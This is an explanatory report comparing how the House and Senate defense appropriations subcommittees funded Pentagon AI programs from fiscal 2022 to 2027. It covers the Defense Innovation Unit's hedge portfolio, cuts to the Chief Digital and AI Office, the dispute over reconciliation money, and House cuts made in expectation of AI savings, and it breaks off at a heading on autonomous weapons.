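# House and Senate Defense Appropriations Subcommittees: How They Have Differed over Military AI Funding

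## How do the two subcommittees set military AI funding?

The defense subcommittees of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the annual bill that pays for most of the US military. The bill covers military pay, operations, weapons purchases and research, while other bills cover military construction and nuclear weapons. The defense bill also sets, line by line, how much the Pentagon gets for artificial intelligence (AI), from shared data platforms to drones that need little human control. Since fiscal year 2022, the two subcommittees have often proposed different amounts for the same AI office or autonomous weapon. US fiscal years begin on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

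Control of both panels changed over these six budget cycles. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee for the fiscal 2022 and 2023 bills, with Ken Calvert, a California Republican, as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). They switched roles in January 2023, when Republicans took the House. In the Senate, Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, chaired the panel for the fiscal 2022 through 2025 bills. His ranking member was Richard Shelby of Alabama for the first two and Susan Collins of Maine for the other two. Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican, became chair in January 2025, with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as ranking member. Different parties ran the two panels only for fiscal 2024 and 2025, so any gap between the chambers in the other years was between panels chaired by the same party.

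### From request to law

The law tells the President to send Congress a budget by the first Monday in February. The amount it asks for a program is the request. Each subcommittee holds hearings, writes its own bill and sends it to the full committee for a vote. The amount the committee proposes for a program is its mark, which may be above or below the request. The committee publishes its marks in a report, along with instructions to the Pentagon. (For fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2027 the Senate committee issued an explanatory statement in place of a numbered report.)

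The two panels then usually negotiate a single text, often as part of a package with other spending bills. In the formal process, each chamber would pass its own bill and a conference committee would settle the differences. A joint explanatory statement gives the final amount for each budget line. Both chambers then pass the text and the President signs it. If that hasn't happened by October 1, much of the government shuts down unless Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues funding, usually near the previous year's level.

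The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is a separate annual bill from the defense appropriations bill. The Armed Services Committees write it, and it sets policy and authorizes programs. It provides no money, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) points out, although it has historically been a guide to what Congress intends. An AI program authorized in the NDAA therefore still needs an appropriation before it has money to spend.

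The money comes in two kinds, discretionary and mandatory. The two subcommittees provide discretionary funding through the annual bill. Mandatory funding, in this context, is one-time defense money from a budget reconciliation law, which the Senate can pass by simple majority under a special procedure. Party leaders and the budget committees control that process, not the appropriators. The main example is Public Law 119-21, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 4, 2025, which gave the Pentagon $152.3 billion that stays available through fiscal 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

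### Why there is no single AI budget

The defense bill has no AI account, so nobody can subtract a Senate AI total from a House one. The money is in dozens of lines with different owners. For fiscal 2026, the research table in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, which is the joint explanatory statement for that year, has separate lines for:

- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's shared data and AI programs;
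- the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys and tests commercial technology for the military;
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research;
- classified programs, the larger of two such lines holding $7.9 billion with no public breakdown.

That is only the "defense-wide" table. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force have their own. Some AI money is also in lines that don't mention AI in their names. For example, Special Operations Command's line for advanced technology got an extra $12.5 million for autonomous flight controls. Any "AI total" would therefore depend on which lines were counted, and it could not include the classified part. The workable approach is to compare the same line or office at each stage.

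### Reading one row of a funding table

Line 164 of the fiscal 2026 table funds development and experiments on JADC2 (Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services). The table lists $275 million in mandatory funding for this line, and $297.801 million in both the budget request and the final bill.

The Pentagon had assigned the program $275 million from the 2025 reconciliation law (first column). The President requested another $297.801 million in the annual bill (second column), and Congress provided exactly that amount (third column). Together, the two sources total $572.8 million. But the subcommittees decided only on the $297.801 million, which they left unchanged, so a comparison of the two panels must exclude the first column.

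Most rows show only the request and the final amount, because no mandatory money went to those items. Brackets mark mandatory money that Congress expected but for which the Pentagon had not yet sent a line-by-line plan.

Where Congress changed a request, the reasons appear below the line item. Line 40, for technology against weapons of mass destruction, fell by $15 million, from a request of $393.469 million to a final $378.469 million. Below it are a $20 million cut for "prior year underexecution", meaning that the program had been slow to spend earlier money, and a $5 million program increase (money Congress adds above the request, often for a named purpose) for an AI cellular kit that gives warning of threats.

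This table does not include either chamber's mark, so a reader has to compare it with the House and Senate committee reports to see what each chamber wanted. The comparison is harder for fiscal 2026 because the House report had no column for the request and showed its marks against fiscal 2025 amounts instead.

These line items limit how the Pentagon can use the money. Under the fiscal 2026 statement, it may spend a program increase only for the purpose named in the table, and it must award the money competitively or give it to programs that won earlier competitions. The Pentagon also needs prior approval from Congress to move money into or out of a research or procurement line once the cumulative amount passes $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less.

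The written instructions follow a different rule from the dollar figures. Language in House Report 119-162 and Senate Report 119-52 carries the same weight as the joint statement unless the joint statement specifically overrides it. On Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, the negotiators replaced the House report's section and expressly kept the Senate's section on air and missile defense. They did not address most other subjects, so both reports stand on those. An order about AI that only one chamber wrote can therefore still apply to the Pentagon even if the joint statement never mentions it.

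### Bill totals and the odd year of 2025

The totals below are discretionary funding in the defense appropriations bill, in billions of dollars. "Not found" means that no total on this basis was found.

| Fiscal year | House | Senate | Enacted | Public law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | not found | not found | not found | 117-103 |
| 2023 | not found | not found | not found | 117-328 |
| 2024 | not found | not found | not found | 118-47 |
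| 2025 | not found | not found | 831.5 (full-year continuing resolution) | 119-4 |
| 2026 | 831.5 | 851.9 | 838.6 | 119-75 |
| 2027 | 1,072 (committee bill) | 1,072.2 (draft) | none yet | stopgap only |

Published totals for the same bill often differ by about half a billion dollars, usually because some leave out a $514 million payment to the CIA's retirement fund. The payment is mandatory spending in the annual bill and is unrelated to reconciliation. With the payment included, the fiscal 2026 totals rise to $832.0 billion for the House, $852.5 billion for the Senate and $839.2 billion enacted.

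Both committees published marks for fiscal 2025 in 2024, and the Senate committee's total was $18.8 billion above the request. But the chambers never negotiated a regular defense bill, and Congress instead passed a continuing resolution for the whole year, at roughly fiscal 2024 levels. The military had never before spent an entire fiscal year under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

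A stopgap of that kind would normally leave the Pentagon without new line-by-line amounts. To address this, Section 1422 of the law required consultations, and the defense committees gave the Pentagon a set of funding tables as part of them. Those tables are the source of the "fiscal 2025 enacted" column in later documents and the closest thing to a final figure for each program. But because that year had no conference and no joint explanatory statement of the usual kind, it is poor evidence of which chamber's position prevailed.

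### Fiscal 2026: two bills, one incomplete request

The administration released its fiscal 2026 request in pieces between May 2 and June 26, 2025. House appropriators published their $831.5 billion bill before the White House had sent a detailed budget, as Defense Daily's *House Defense Appropriators Unveil Flat FY '26 Bill* reported. The full committee approved it 36 to 27 on June 12, and the House passed it 221 to 209 on July 18.

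The Senate committee waited until July 31 to approve its version, by 26 to 3. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) still called the request late and incomplete, and said some basic budget documents had arrived weeks after the Secretary of Defense testified about them. The Senate bill never reached a floor vote. The negotiated act became law on February 3, 2026, after a 42-day shutdown, a stopgap funding law and a second, four-day lapse in funding.

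The compromise total was about a third of the way from the House figure to the Senate figure. The House bill was $20.4 billion smaller than the Senate's, but it had more for research and development, at $147.7 billion against $140.5 billion by the Congressional Research Service's count. The Senate's extra money was mostly in operations and maintenance. The final research figure was $145.9 billion, much closer to the House's. Most of the Pentagon's named AI offices draw on research accounts, so the research figure matters more for them than the bill's total.

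### The dispute over mandatory money

The administration counted $113.3 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law as part of its fiscal 2026 budget request. Some programs therefore had little or nothing in the discretionary request because the Pentagon expected to fund them with mandatory money from that law. One Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) budget line, for instance, had $869 million in mandatory money and no discretionary request.

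According to the joint statement for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon identified $26.6 billion in shortfalls caused by mismatches between its request and the reconciliation law. The annual act provided only $8.4 billion more than the request in total, so the negotiators left most of the shortfalls unfilled.

McConnell's committee has argued more broadly against the practice in two consecutive years. It says that weapons makers invest in new capacity when they can see steady annual budgets, and that a one-time payment does not give them that assurance. The fiscal 2027 statement adds that programs funded through reconciliation can stall under a continuing resolution, which does not extend them. It also says that the Pentagon has been slow to commit the money, with only about half committed nearly a year after the 2025 law passed. Congress gave the Pentagon until 2029 to commit the funds, however,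 which weakens the second point.

For fiscal 2027 the administration again split its budget, into $1.15 trillion in discretionary funding and $350 billion in mandatory funding (Breaking Defense, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026). This time the mandatory part depended on a law that Congress had not passed. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reports that McConnell told a hearing on June 9 that another reconciliation bill was "really not an option", and that Collins, who now chairs the full Senate committee, agreed. Calvert raised the same objection in the House, warning his colleagues that the reconciliation route was uncertain.

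### Where the fiscal 2027 bills stand

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 24, 2026, by 34 to 27. The committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) lists President Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security among the priorities the bill advances. It also reports that Republicans voted down a Democratic amendment that they said would have "stifled AI innovation," but it does not give the amendment's terms. The committee filed the bill on June 26 as H.R. 9495, with House Report 119-715. LegiScan's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) listed no floor vote as of September 1.

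The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the Senate text with four other spending bills on November 16, almost five months after the House committee's vote. The text is a committee print, a draft prepared for markup, with blanks for the bill and report numbers. Its marks show what McConnell's panel wants, but they have less standing than the House marks, which the full House committee has approved.

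The two chambers' totals are nearly identical, and both are close to the request. The Senate draft, at more than a trillion dollars, is $25 million below it. Within that total, the Senate panel added $92 billion above the discretionary request in areas such as munitions, drones and missile defense. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, describes nearly $69 billion of the bill as money that the administration had requested as mandatory. Because the total stayed flat, the panel had to offset these additions elsewhere in the bill, partly by paying for several ships in installments. The summary lists the Pentagon's main drone and counter-drone organizations among the programs that gain discretionary money.

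Neither bill has become law. The Senate passed a stopgap 90 to 6 on August 8, and the House cleared it 370 to 48 on September 1. President Trump signed it the next day, and it runs through December 11, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* explained that the Pentagon cannot use the stopgap's funds to begin producing a weapon that had no production money in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or to raise production beyond what fiscal 2026 funds can sustain. It also cannot use them to start a project that had no appropriation in fiscal 2026. A new autonomous system that depends on fiscal 2027 money from the annual bill has to wait.

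On December 7, four days before the shutdown deadline, Congress still had no deal. Rosenberg (2026) wrote in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Senate leaders wanted a large year-end package that would fund the government into early 2027, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Either route would delay the full-year defense bill again. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills, only about another stopgap until February or March, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

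## How did the House and Senate differ over the Defense Innovation Unit?

The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to sign contracts with technology companies that rarely sell to the military. AI and autonomy are among its main fields. It was a small office until fiscal 2024, when the House committee proposed to give it $1.033 billion and the Senate committee proposed $107 million. The final law provided an amount close to the House figure.

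The table shows discretionary funding for DIU in millions of dollars. "Not found" means that no DIU figure was found for that stage.

| Fiscal year | Request | House mark | Senate mark | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | not found | not found | not found | 43 |
| 2023 | not found | not found | not found | 112 or 191 |
| 2024 | 104.7 | 1,033.1 | 107.2 | 946 or 983 |
| 2025 | not found | not found | not found | not found |
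| 2026 | 48.4 | not found | not found | 429.5 (plus about 1,025 mandatory) |
| 2027 | not found | about 1,100 | not found | none yet |

Some years have two figures because DIU's money is in several accounts and people add them up differently. The lower figure for fiscal 2023 comes from *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*, an analysis from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and leaves out the National Security Innovation Network, which DIU oversees. The higher one, from C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit would get major funding boost in spending bill* (2024), covers multiple accounts. For the fiscal 2024 request, DIU's main line was $104.7 million, but AIP put the total at $120 million, probably by adding $15.1 million for National Security Innovation Capital, a DIU program that funds hardware startups.

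### Calvert's "hedge portfolio"

Ken Calvert's first defense bill as subcommittee chair was for fiscal 2024. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (House Report 118-121, 2023) recommended $1,033,064,000 for DIU to begin fielding a "hedge portfolio" within one to three years. The portfolio would consist of large numbers of cheap, modular systems, such as drones, small munitions, satellites, sensor nodes and AI agents.

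"Hedge" here has its financial meaning, a small stake that pays off if the main bet goes badly, and the main bet was the existing arsenal and the companies that build it. The committee worried that current weapons carry tactical and logistical risks and that the defense industry lacks capacity and variety. It had seen Ukraine use unconventional weapons from unconventional suppliers, and it wanted the Pentagon's scattered innovation offices to do something similar at scale.

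The idea came from outside Congress. AIP traces it to former DIU director Mike Brown and Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, who had just retired as chief of naval research. Brown called the proposed increase a "huge start" but said the portfolio would need more money. C4ISRNET's *House panel eyes billion dollar Pentagon fund to push commercial tech* (2023) also credited the strategy to Brown.

The increase looks tenfold, but about a third of it was money that the Pentagon had already requested for other programs. The tables in a print of the report from the House Appropriations Committee (2023) divide the total among three research lines:

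| DIU line, fiscal 2024 | Request ($ million) | House mark ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Main DIU line | 104.7 | 192.7 |
| Prototyping | 0 | 190.6 |
| Fielding | 0 | 649.8 |
| Total | 104.7 | 1,033.1 |

Transfers from other programs account for $315.9 million of this. The largest was $100 million from a procurement line for defenses against small drones. Others came from 5G wireless, quantum technology and energy programs. Subtracting the transfers and the original request leaves $612.5 million in program increases, which is the better measure of how much more the House wanted to spend on this work.

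Calvert's panel also proposed giving DIU unusual freedom in how it spent the $649.8 million fielding line. Congress normally funds research, equipment purchases and operation separately, so a successful prototype may have to wait for a different kind of funding. The panel put the money in "budget activity eight", a category created for software, and proposed letting DIU use it for hardware too, so that the same money could pay for development, production and operation.

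In return, the committee wanted DIU to submit a spending plan with ten candidate projects within 90 days of enactment. DIU would then report every quarter on each project's cost, risks, milestones and plans for handing the system to a military service. Each service would also have to name one office to lead its work with unconventional suppliers.

The bill separately included $300 million to expand the pilot program to Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), which buys new technology instead of developing it. A supporter told the House that APFIT would help bridge the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a production contract, according to the Congressional Record (2023).

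### Tester's alternative

Jon Tester's Senate panel added only $2.5 million to the request for DIU's main line. It had more money to add but did not think DIU was the place for it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), a draft report from that July, proposed $5.1 billion more than the request for the bill as a whole, counting $8 billion in emergency funds.

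As AIP noted, Senate appropriators never responded directly to the House plan, but they explained at length why they distrusted new innovation schemes. They said the Pentagon already had "ample authorities" to buy technology flexibly. Their bill also included more than $1.2 billion for existing funds that help promising prototypes mature. The senators thought the Pentagon was underusing its two small-business research programs, which were receiving about $2 billion a year.

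They also worried about control. Faster buying could mean skipping checks meant to prevent waste and cost growth. If every new innovation office can run its own purchases, the officials who normally manage acquisition lose authority, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible when a project fails.

The House and Senate disagreed more sharply over the Office of Strategic Capital. The Pentagon set up the office in December 2022 to help companies working on important technologies get private investment, and requested $99 million for it for fiscal 2024. The House provided the full amount and the legal authority to make loans. The Senate Appropriations Committee called the request "unexecutable" because the administration had not formally asked for the authority it needed to spend the money.

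In place of the hedge portfolio, the Senate offered $20 million for a pilot public-private partnership that would invest in at least ten businesses, with no more than 20 percent going to any one of them. The pilot was modeled on In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that the government funds to back technology useful to intelligence agencies. It was to concentrate on domestic manufacturing and supply chains and, unlike the hedge portfolio, would not have bought drones for commanders.

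The Senate draft also put the usual limits on every increase in the bill, a named purpose and a competitive award.

### The fiscal 2024 settlement

In March 2024 the negotiators gave DIU more than 90 percent of the House mark. C4ISRNET put the amount at $983 million, while MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, put it at $946 million. The $37 million difference may come from the network and startup programs mentioned above, since their requests add up to almost exactly that amount.

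The fielding line received $589.4 million, according to Defense Daily's *Congressional Appropriators Bet Big On DIU In FY ’24 Appropriations Bill*. The House had proposed about $60 million more, and the Pentagon had requested nothing. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of the final act includes the fielding line and the use of budget activity eight.

Congress still placed conditions on DIU's funding. It spread the fielding money over more than a dozen categories, and the House's reporting requirements for DIU remained in force except where the joint explanatory statement, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), overrode them.

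There is little evidence for fiscal 2025. When the House opened debate on its bill in June 2024, a speaker said it built on the previous year's priorities, including innovation (Congressional Record, 2024). But we found no DIU amount in either chamber's mark or in the funding tables that followed the full-year continuing resolution, so we cannot tell whether the Senate had come to agree with the House.

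### Fiscal 2026: more money, less of it annual

The administration requested $48.4 million in discretionary funding for DIU in fiscal 2026, less than half of its fiscal 2024 request. Congress added $381.1 million in the final agreement, bringing the total to $429.5 million, almost nine times the request. The agreement divided this total among three research lines of $140.0 million, $15.0 million and $274.5 million.

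The tables list about $1.025 billion in one-time mandatory money from the 2025 reconciliation law beside those amounts. That is roughly 70 percent of the combined total of about $1.45 billion.

So DIU had more to spend in total than in fiscal 2024, but its annual discretionary funding had fallen by more than half. Neither figure alone shows how Congress's support for the unit had changed, because the two subcommittees added money to a very small request, while the reconciliation law supplied most of the growth.

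These additions can't be credited to one chamber, because the final tables don't show who proposed them and neither committee's DIU mark was found. In its summary of the final act, the House Appropriations Committee did promote the "elevated" funding for DIU and APFIT as a way to increase competition.

DIU could direct only $90.1 million of the $381.1 million as it liked, because Congress had specified items for the other $291.0 million, or about 76 percent. Even if DIU could also decide how to use the $48.4 million in the original request, it would control $138.5 million, or about a third of its discretionary funding.

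The rules for moving money give the Pentagon little room to get around this. The joint statement from the Senate Appropriations Committee makes each named increase a "congressional special interest item", which the Pentagon must carry in its accounts at the stated amount. The 20 percent rule also limits ordinary transfers. On DIU's $15.0 million line, the Pentagon would need approval from Congress once transfers passed $3 million.

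When appropriators name a purpose for DIU's money, they decide what DIU will buy, or at least what kind of thing, before DIU has talked to the commands that will use it. DIU normally still chooses the company.

DIU may have had more discretion over the mandatory money. The Pentagon allocated that money to budget lines in its own spending plan, and the named program increases in the annual bill did not apply to it. But DIU cannot count on a similar amount every year, so the mandatory money is a poor basis for promising a startup several years of orders.

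### Fiscal 2027: a return to annual funding

The House bill for fiscal 2027 has about $1.1 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and $600 million for the Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT) program. The House Appropriations Committee's summary combines them as "over $1.7 billion". If enacted, the DIU amount would be more than two and a half times its discretionary funding for fiscal 2026, but about a quarter less than its total for that year, which included mandatory funding. APFIT would get twice the amount in the House bill for fiscal 2024.

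No DIU or APFIT amount was found for Mitch McConnell's Senate draft. His panel has objected for two years to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, which suggests that it favors annual funding. But that objection is about how to fund defense programs and doesn't show how large he thinks DIU should be.

The chambers have moved closer on the weapons themselves. The fiscal 2026 joint statement, which both subcommittees negotiated, supports low-cost munitions from new suppliers and adds money to speed up their development and purchase. The House bill for fiscal 2027 goes further, with $836 million to buy such systems. Cheap, numerous weapons no longer depend on DIU for funding, which weakens one of the original arguments for a large central fund.

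### Is a large central fund a good idea?

The best argument for giving DIU money that is not tied to a particular product is timing. A company that has a useful drone ready in March, just after the budget request is due, may have to wait for the following year's request and then for Congress to pass a bill. With flexible money already in hand, DIU can start sooner. It can also buy something that several commands need but no single service wants to pay for.

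The House plan for fiscal 2024 included $220 million for the Defense Innovation Unit to help combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, adopt early versions of new systems. Developers would work next to the people using the equipment and change it as they learned. A commentator in War on the Rocks called the bill the "single most promising proposal" they had seen for bringing commercial technology into the military.

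An office with a budget of around $100 million may not be able to spend $1 billion well. Calvert's panel had partly anticipated this. Several of its transfers moved staff positions to DIU along with the money, according to House Appropriations Committee tables. The panel also ordered a report on DIU's hiring speed, facilities, security and legal powers. That was sensible, but the report was due 90 days after the money became law, so the committee was proposing the money before it knew whether DIU had the people to manage it.

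Keeping drones in service after DIU's first purchase is a harder problem. DIU can buy an initial batch, but the Army or Navy usually has to train operators, replace losses and keep buying. The House sought to involve the services early, through their lead offices and $134 million for joint fielding work. The House Appropriations Committee also told DIU to describe the planned handover for every project. This would reveal a missing plan, but it could not make a service budget for the drone two years later. That limit lends some support to Tester's preference for existing programs, although they had not solved the problem either.

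On oversight, the House sought to give DIU more freedom in advance and ask for more information afterward, a reasonable trade if the reports arrive on time and are read. In the fiscal 2026 joint statement, House and Senate negotiators took up the Senate's earlier concern about weakened controls. They endorsed faster buying but warned that quickly delivering ineffective weapons at "exorbitant cost" would not help the military. They also worried that recent cuts to the Pentagon's acquisition workforce would slow the reforms.

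Congress has made it difficult to test the flexible version of the fund. The 2024 House report said that projects should begin with a problem and work out the requirements along the way. But the table in the same report set aside $23 million for autonomous vertical-takeoff aircraft for logistics and $5 million for an amphibious vehicle. If a commander's problem required something else, that money could not easily be redirected.

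In that House mark, two broad purposes made up 58 percent of the new money for DIU, with $220 million for combatant commands and $134 million for joint fielding. In the fiscal 2026 agreement, only 24 percent of the added money had no named purpose. The comparison is imperfect because one is a House proposal and the other a final deal, and even the two broad amounts in 2024 had a stated use. But it suggests that Congress has become more willing to fund DIU than to let it choose what to buy.

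## How did they treat the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office?

In fiscal 2026 Congress gave the three identifiable research lines of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) $803.5 million, about $50 million less than the administration had requested. The Senate committee had proposed a deeper cut, citing missing information. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), by contrast, got a large increase.

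The House's fiscal 2027 bill also cuts $1 billion from budgets across the Pentagon to reflect savings the House expects from AI.

### What CDAO's budget pays for

CDAO began with a 2021 memo that made its chief the Pentagon's senior official for data, AI and digital work. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the memo also placed CDAO between the Secretary's office and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The Chief Data Officer had to work in line with CDAO but still reported to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. In 2022 CDAO took over the work of the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's earlier central AI office, and Defense Daily reported that all three had stopped operating as independent entities.

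Three lines in the fiscal 2026 research budget make up the core of CDAO's funding:

- Alpha-1 Development Activities pays for shared AI tools and prototypes. The aim, as HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* describes it, is to make AI easier to adopt by investing in common, reusable technology.
- Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities pays for software platforms that many parts of the Pentagon use.
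- A small line for demonstration and validation pays for trying out prototypes.

Only the smallest of these has CDAO's name in its title. CDAO's budget justification for the year was not available to confirm the grouping. The grouping also leaves out any money for staff and running costs in the operation and maintenance account.

The names of the budget lines also change from year to year. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows a fiscal 2026 request of zero for the line named after the office. The office still had a research budget request under Alpha-1 and Enterprise Platforms, which together totaled $844.6 million.

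The Senate report and the joint explanatory statement both list the Alpha-1 request as $441.8 million. This official figure is safer to use than HigherGov's $582.6 million. The extra $140.8 million might be mandatory money that the administration hoped to use, but the joint statement's table lists no mandatory amount for Alpha-1.

We found no House or Senate mark for JAIC in fiscal 2022, or for CDAO in fiscal 2023, 2024, 2025 or 2027. Fiscal 2026 is therefore the only year in which a committee's position can be compared with the outcome, so we cannot identify a trend.

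### The fiscal 2026 cuts

All amounts are discretionary funding in millions of dollars.

| CDAO line, fiscal 2026 | Request | House mark | Senate mark | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-1 | 441.8 | not found | 380.9 | 401.6 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | 402.8 | not found | 392.8 | 392.8 |
| Demonstration and validation | 9.2 | not found | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Total | 853.8 | not found | 782.8 | 803.5 |

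The cuts to Alpha-1 and Enterprise Platforms almost certainly came from the Senate. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee cut $61.0 million from Alpha-1 and $10.0 million from Enterprise Platforms, citing "insufficient information" for each. The final agreement contains the same amounts and the same explanation. The House committee had approved its bill two weeks before the administration finished releasing its request, so it could not have used $441.8 million as the starting point for a cut to Alpha-1.

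The final agreement then added $20.7 million to Alpha-1, with $5.7 million for "AI-ready data" (data organized so that AI systems can use it) and $15 million for a shared autonomy platform. Neither item was in the Senate's table. They probably came from the House, though the negotiators could have added them at the end. At least one House proposal did reach the final act without being in the Senate's table. The House Appropriations Committee recommended $10 million to monitor weapons for cyberattacks in near real time, and the final act funded it in full.

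The Senate panel wasn't generous to DIU either. Senate Report 119-52 recommends $62.4 million for DIU, only $14 million more than the request, so most of DIU's large increase must have come from the House or the final negotiations.

CDAO can't easily replace the $61 million cut from Alpha-1 with money from elsewhere in the Pentagon's budget. Under the transfer limits in the Senate Appropriations Committee's joint statement, replacing all of it would require approval from the defense committees that made the cut.

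### Did the Senate doubt AI or the paperwork?

The Senate committee's cuts to CDAO seem to have been mostly about paperwork. Its table for defense-wide research lists six cuts for "insufficient information", and four of them were outside CDAO. One was to laser weapons and another was to analytic studies. The committee also cut the entire $20.3 million request for a program on multi-domain operations, which combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

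The committee used harsher labels for work it did not want. It called a $169.1 million biomanufacturing request "unjustified" and cut $8 million of special operations money for unmanned systems as "excess to need", but it used neither label for CDAO. It also added small amounts for AI to the Air Force's research budget, including $2 million for teaming people with autonomous systems and $1.5 million for using AI to predict how aerospace materials will perform.

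Complaints about missing information that year went well beyond AI. The House and Senate negotiators took $400 million from the Pentagon's program for testing technology because the office in charge had not supplied a test roadmap or a workable plan for its growth. They also wrote that they could not properly assess the money for specific Golden Dome programs, and ordered a full spending plan within 60 days.

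CDAO still fared worse than most. Two of its lines accounted for $71.0 million, or 63 percent, of the $111.9 million that the Senate committee cut for insufficient information. The committee recommended 8.3 percent less than the request for the three CDAO lines, compared with 2.4 percent less for defense-wide research as a whole. The gap was wider in the final act, which funded defense-wide research at 3.9 percent above the request and CDAO's lines at 5.9 percent below it.

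Either CDAO's budget documents were unusually thin or the senators were less willing to give the office the benefit of the doubt, and the two-word explanation is too short to show which. The exact amount taken from Alpha-1, $60,970,000, suggests that committee staff had particular projects in mind, while the round $10 million taken from Enterprise Platforms looks more like a general deduction.

The Pentagon had six months between the Senate report and the final act to send better documents. But the negotiators kept five of the six cuts in full and restored only $2.3 million of the sixth, on multi-domain operations. Perhaps the documents never came. The negotiators also had far more demands than money, which made it easy to keep cuts that someone had already justified.

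### What Congress asked CDAO to report

Congress had earlier asked CDAO to help with this problem. In the joint statement for fiscal 2024, it told CDAO to work with the Pentagon's comptroller and the director of DIU on a plan for a secure website for budget and acquisition data. The plan was due in late May 2024, 60 days after the law passed in March, but the Department of Defense's *Report on the Creation of a Congressional Budget and Acquisition Data Web* (2024) is dated October. The following year, the Senate committee cut CDAO's budget for lack of information.

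Both chambers gave that order, so it is little evidence of how they differed. The House committee's written instructions on defense-wide research for fiscal 2026 cover topics from weapons cybersecurity to indoor air quality, but none concerns CDAO. However, Section 8158 of the House bill, as summarized by the House Appropriations Committee (2025), required budget documents and quarterly reports on reconciliation money in general, which would cover any that reached CDAO.

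Neither chamber appears to have given CDAO an order on the responsible use of AI in these years. On testing, the two committees were more concerned with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon had reorganized that office and cut its staff by 75 percent.

Both chambers objected to the shrinking of the Pentagon's independent testing office. The House wanted a report within 30 days on which tests had stopped and how independent testing would continue, and the final agreement allowed 60 days. The negotiators also provided $336.1 million for operational testing, $18 million above the request, and restricted the Pentagon's ability to move the money. They listed space, cyber, undersea and electromagnetic systems, but not AI, as areas with a growing need for tests, although AI-enabled weapons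 would still depend on the same smaller office for an independent check.

### Cutting the budget in advance for AI savings

The House has twice reduced Pentagon funding because it expected AI to lower costs. Ken Calvert's fiscal 2024 bill cut money for the civilian workforce, on the theory that software could take over some of the work. The fiscal 2027 bill cuts $1 billion across the whole department for the same reason.

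This cut works differently from the one to Alpha-1, where Congress decided which program would lose money. Here Congress removes money in anticipation of a department-wide saving, and the Pentagon has to find the saving afterward. If AI does make offices cheaper to run, the Pentagon can absorb the cut without losing anything it needs, but otherwise it has to spend less on something else.

The fiscal 2026 House bill used this method without citing AI. Four sections reduced funding to account for savings expected from the reconciliation bill, cheaper fuel, cooperation with the Department of Government Efficiency, and better management. The general provisions, which also include some additions, lowered the House total by a net $7.8 billion.

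Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee presented such cuts as a way to achieve real efficiency. The committee's fiscal 2026 report said that writing reductions into law produced "true budget savings" from the administration's drive against waste, although the committee admitted in the same passage that it could not examine up-to-date data on how programs were spending their money. Its summary of the fiscal 2027 bill, *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), again lists optimizing the department among the bill's main aims.

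The $1 billion is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the House bill, and the Pentagon could probably absorb it, but it is more than CDAO's three research lines received in fiscal 2026. We found no calculation behind the figure. That matters more for AI savings than for fuel savings, which anyone can check against the price of fuel. To check an AI saving, the Pentagon would have to know what a task cost before, what it costs now with the software included, and whether the hours saved led to lower spending or just to other work.

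We found no Democratic statement on this cut. The closest thing to an objection is in the fiscal 2026 joint statement, where negotiators from both parties warned about cuts to the acquisition workforce and ordered a workforce strategy within 180 days. Their concern applies here too, because the Pentagon needs contracting officers and engineers to buy AI systems and get them working. Cutting staff before the software is in place could delay the savings that were supposed to justify the cut.

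The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 has no known equivalent of the $1 billion cut. Mitch McConnell's panel also looks for savings, but in fiscal 2026 it said it found them in "inefficient or underperforming programs" and moved the money to more urgent needs. It also argued that the defense total should keep rising faster than inflation. Under the Senate panel's approach to savings, an AI project has to show results, or at least adequate documentation, before the committee changes its budget, whereas the House assumes the results in advance with its $1 billion cut.

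## How did they differ over autonomous weapons and drones?

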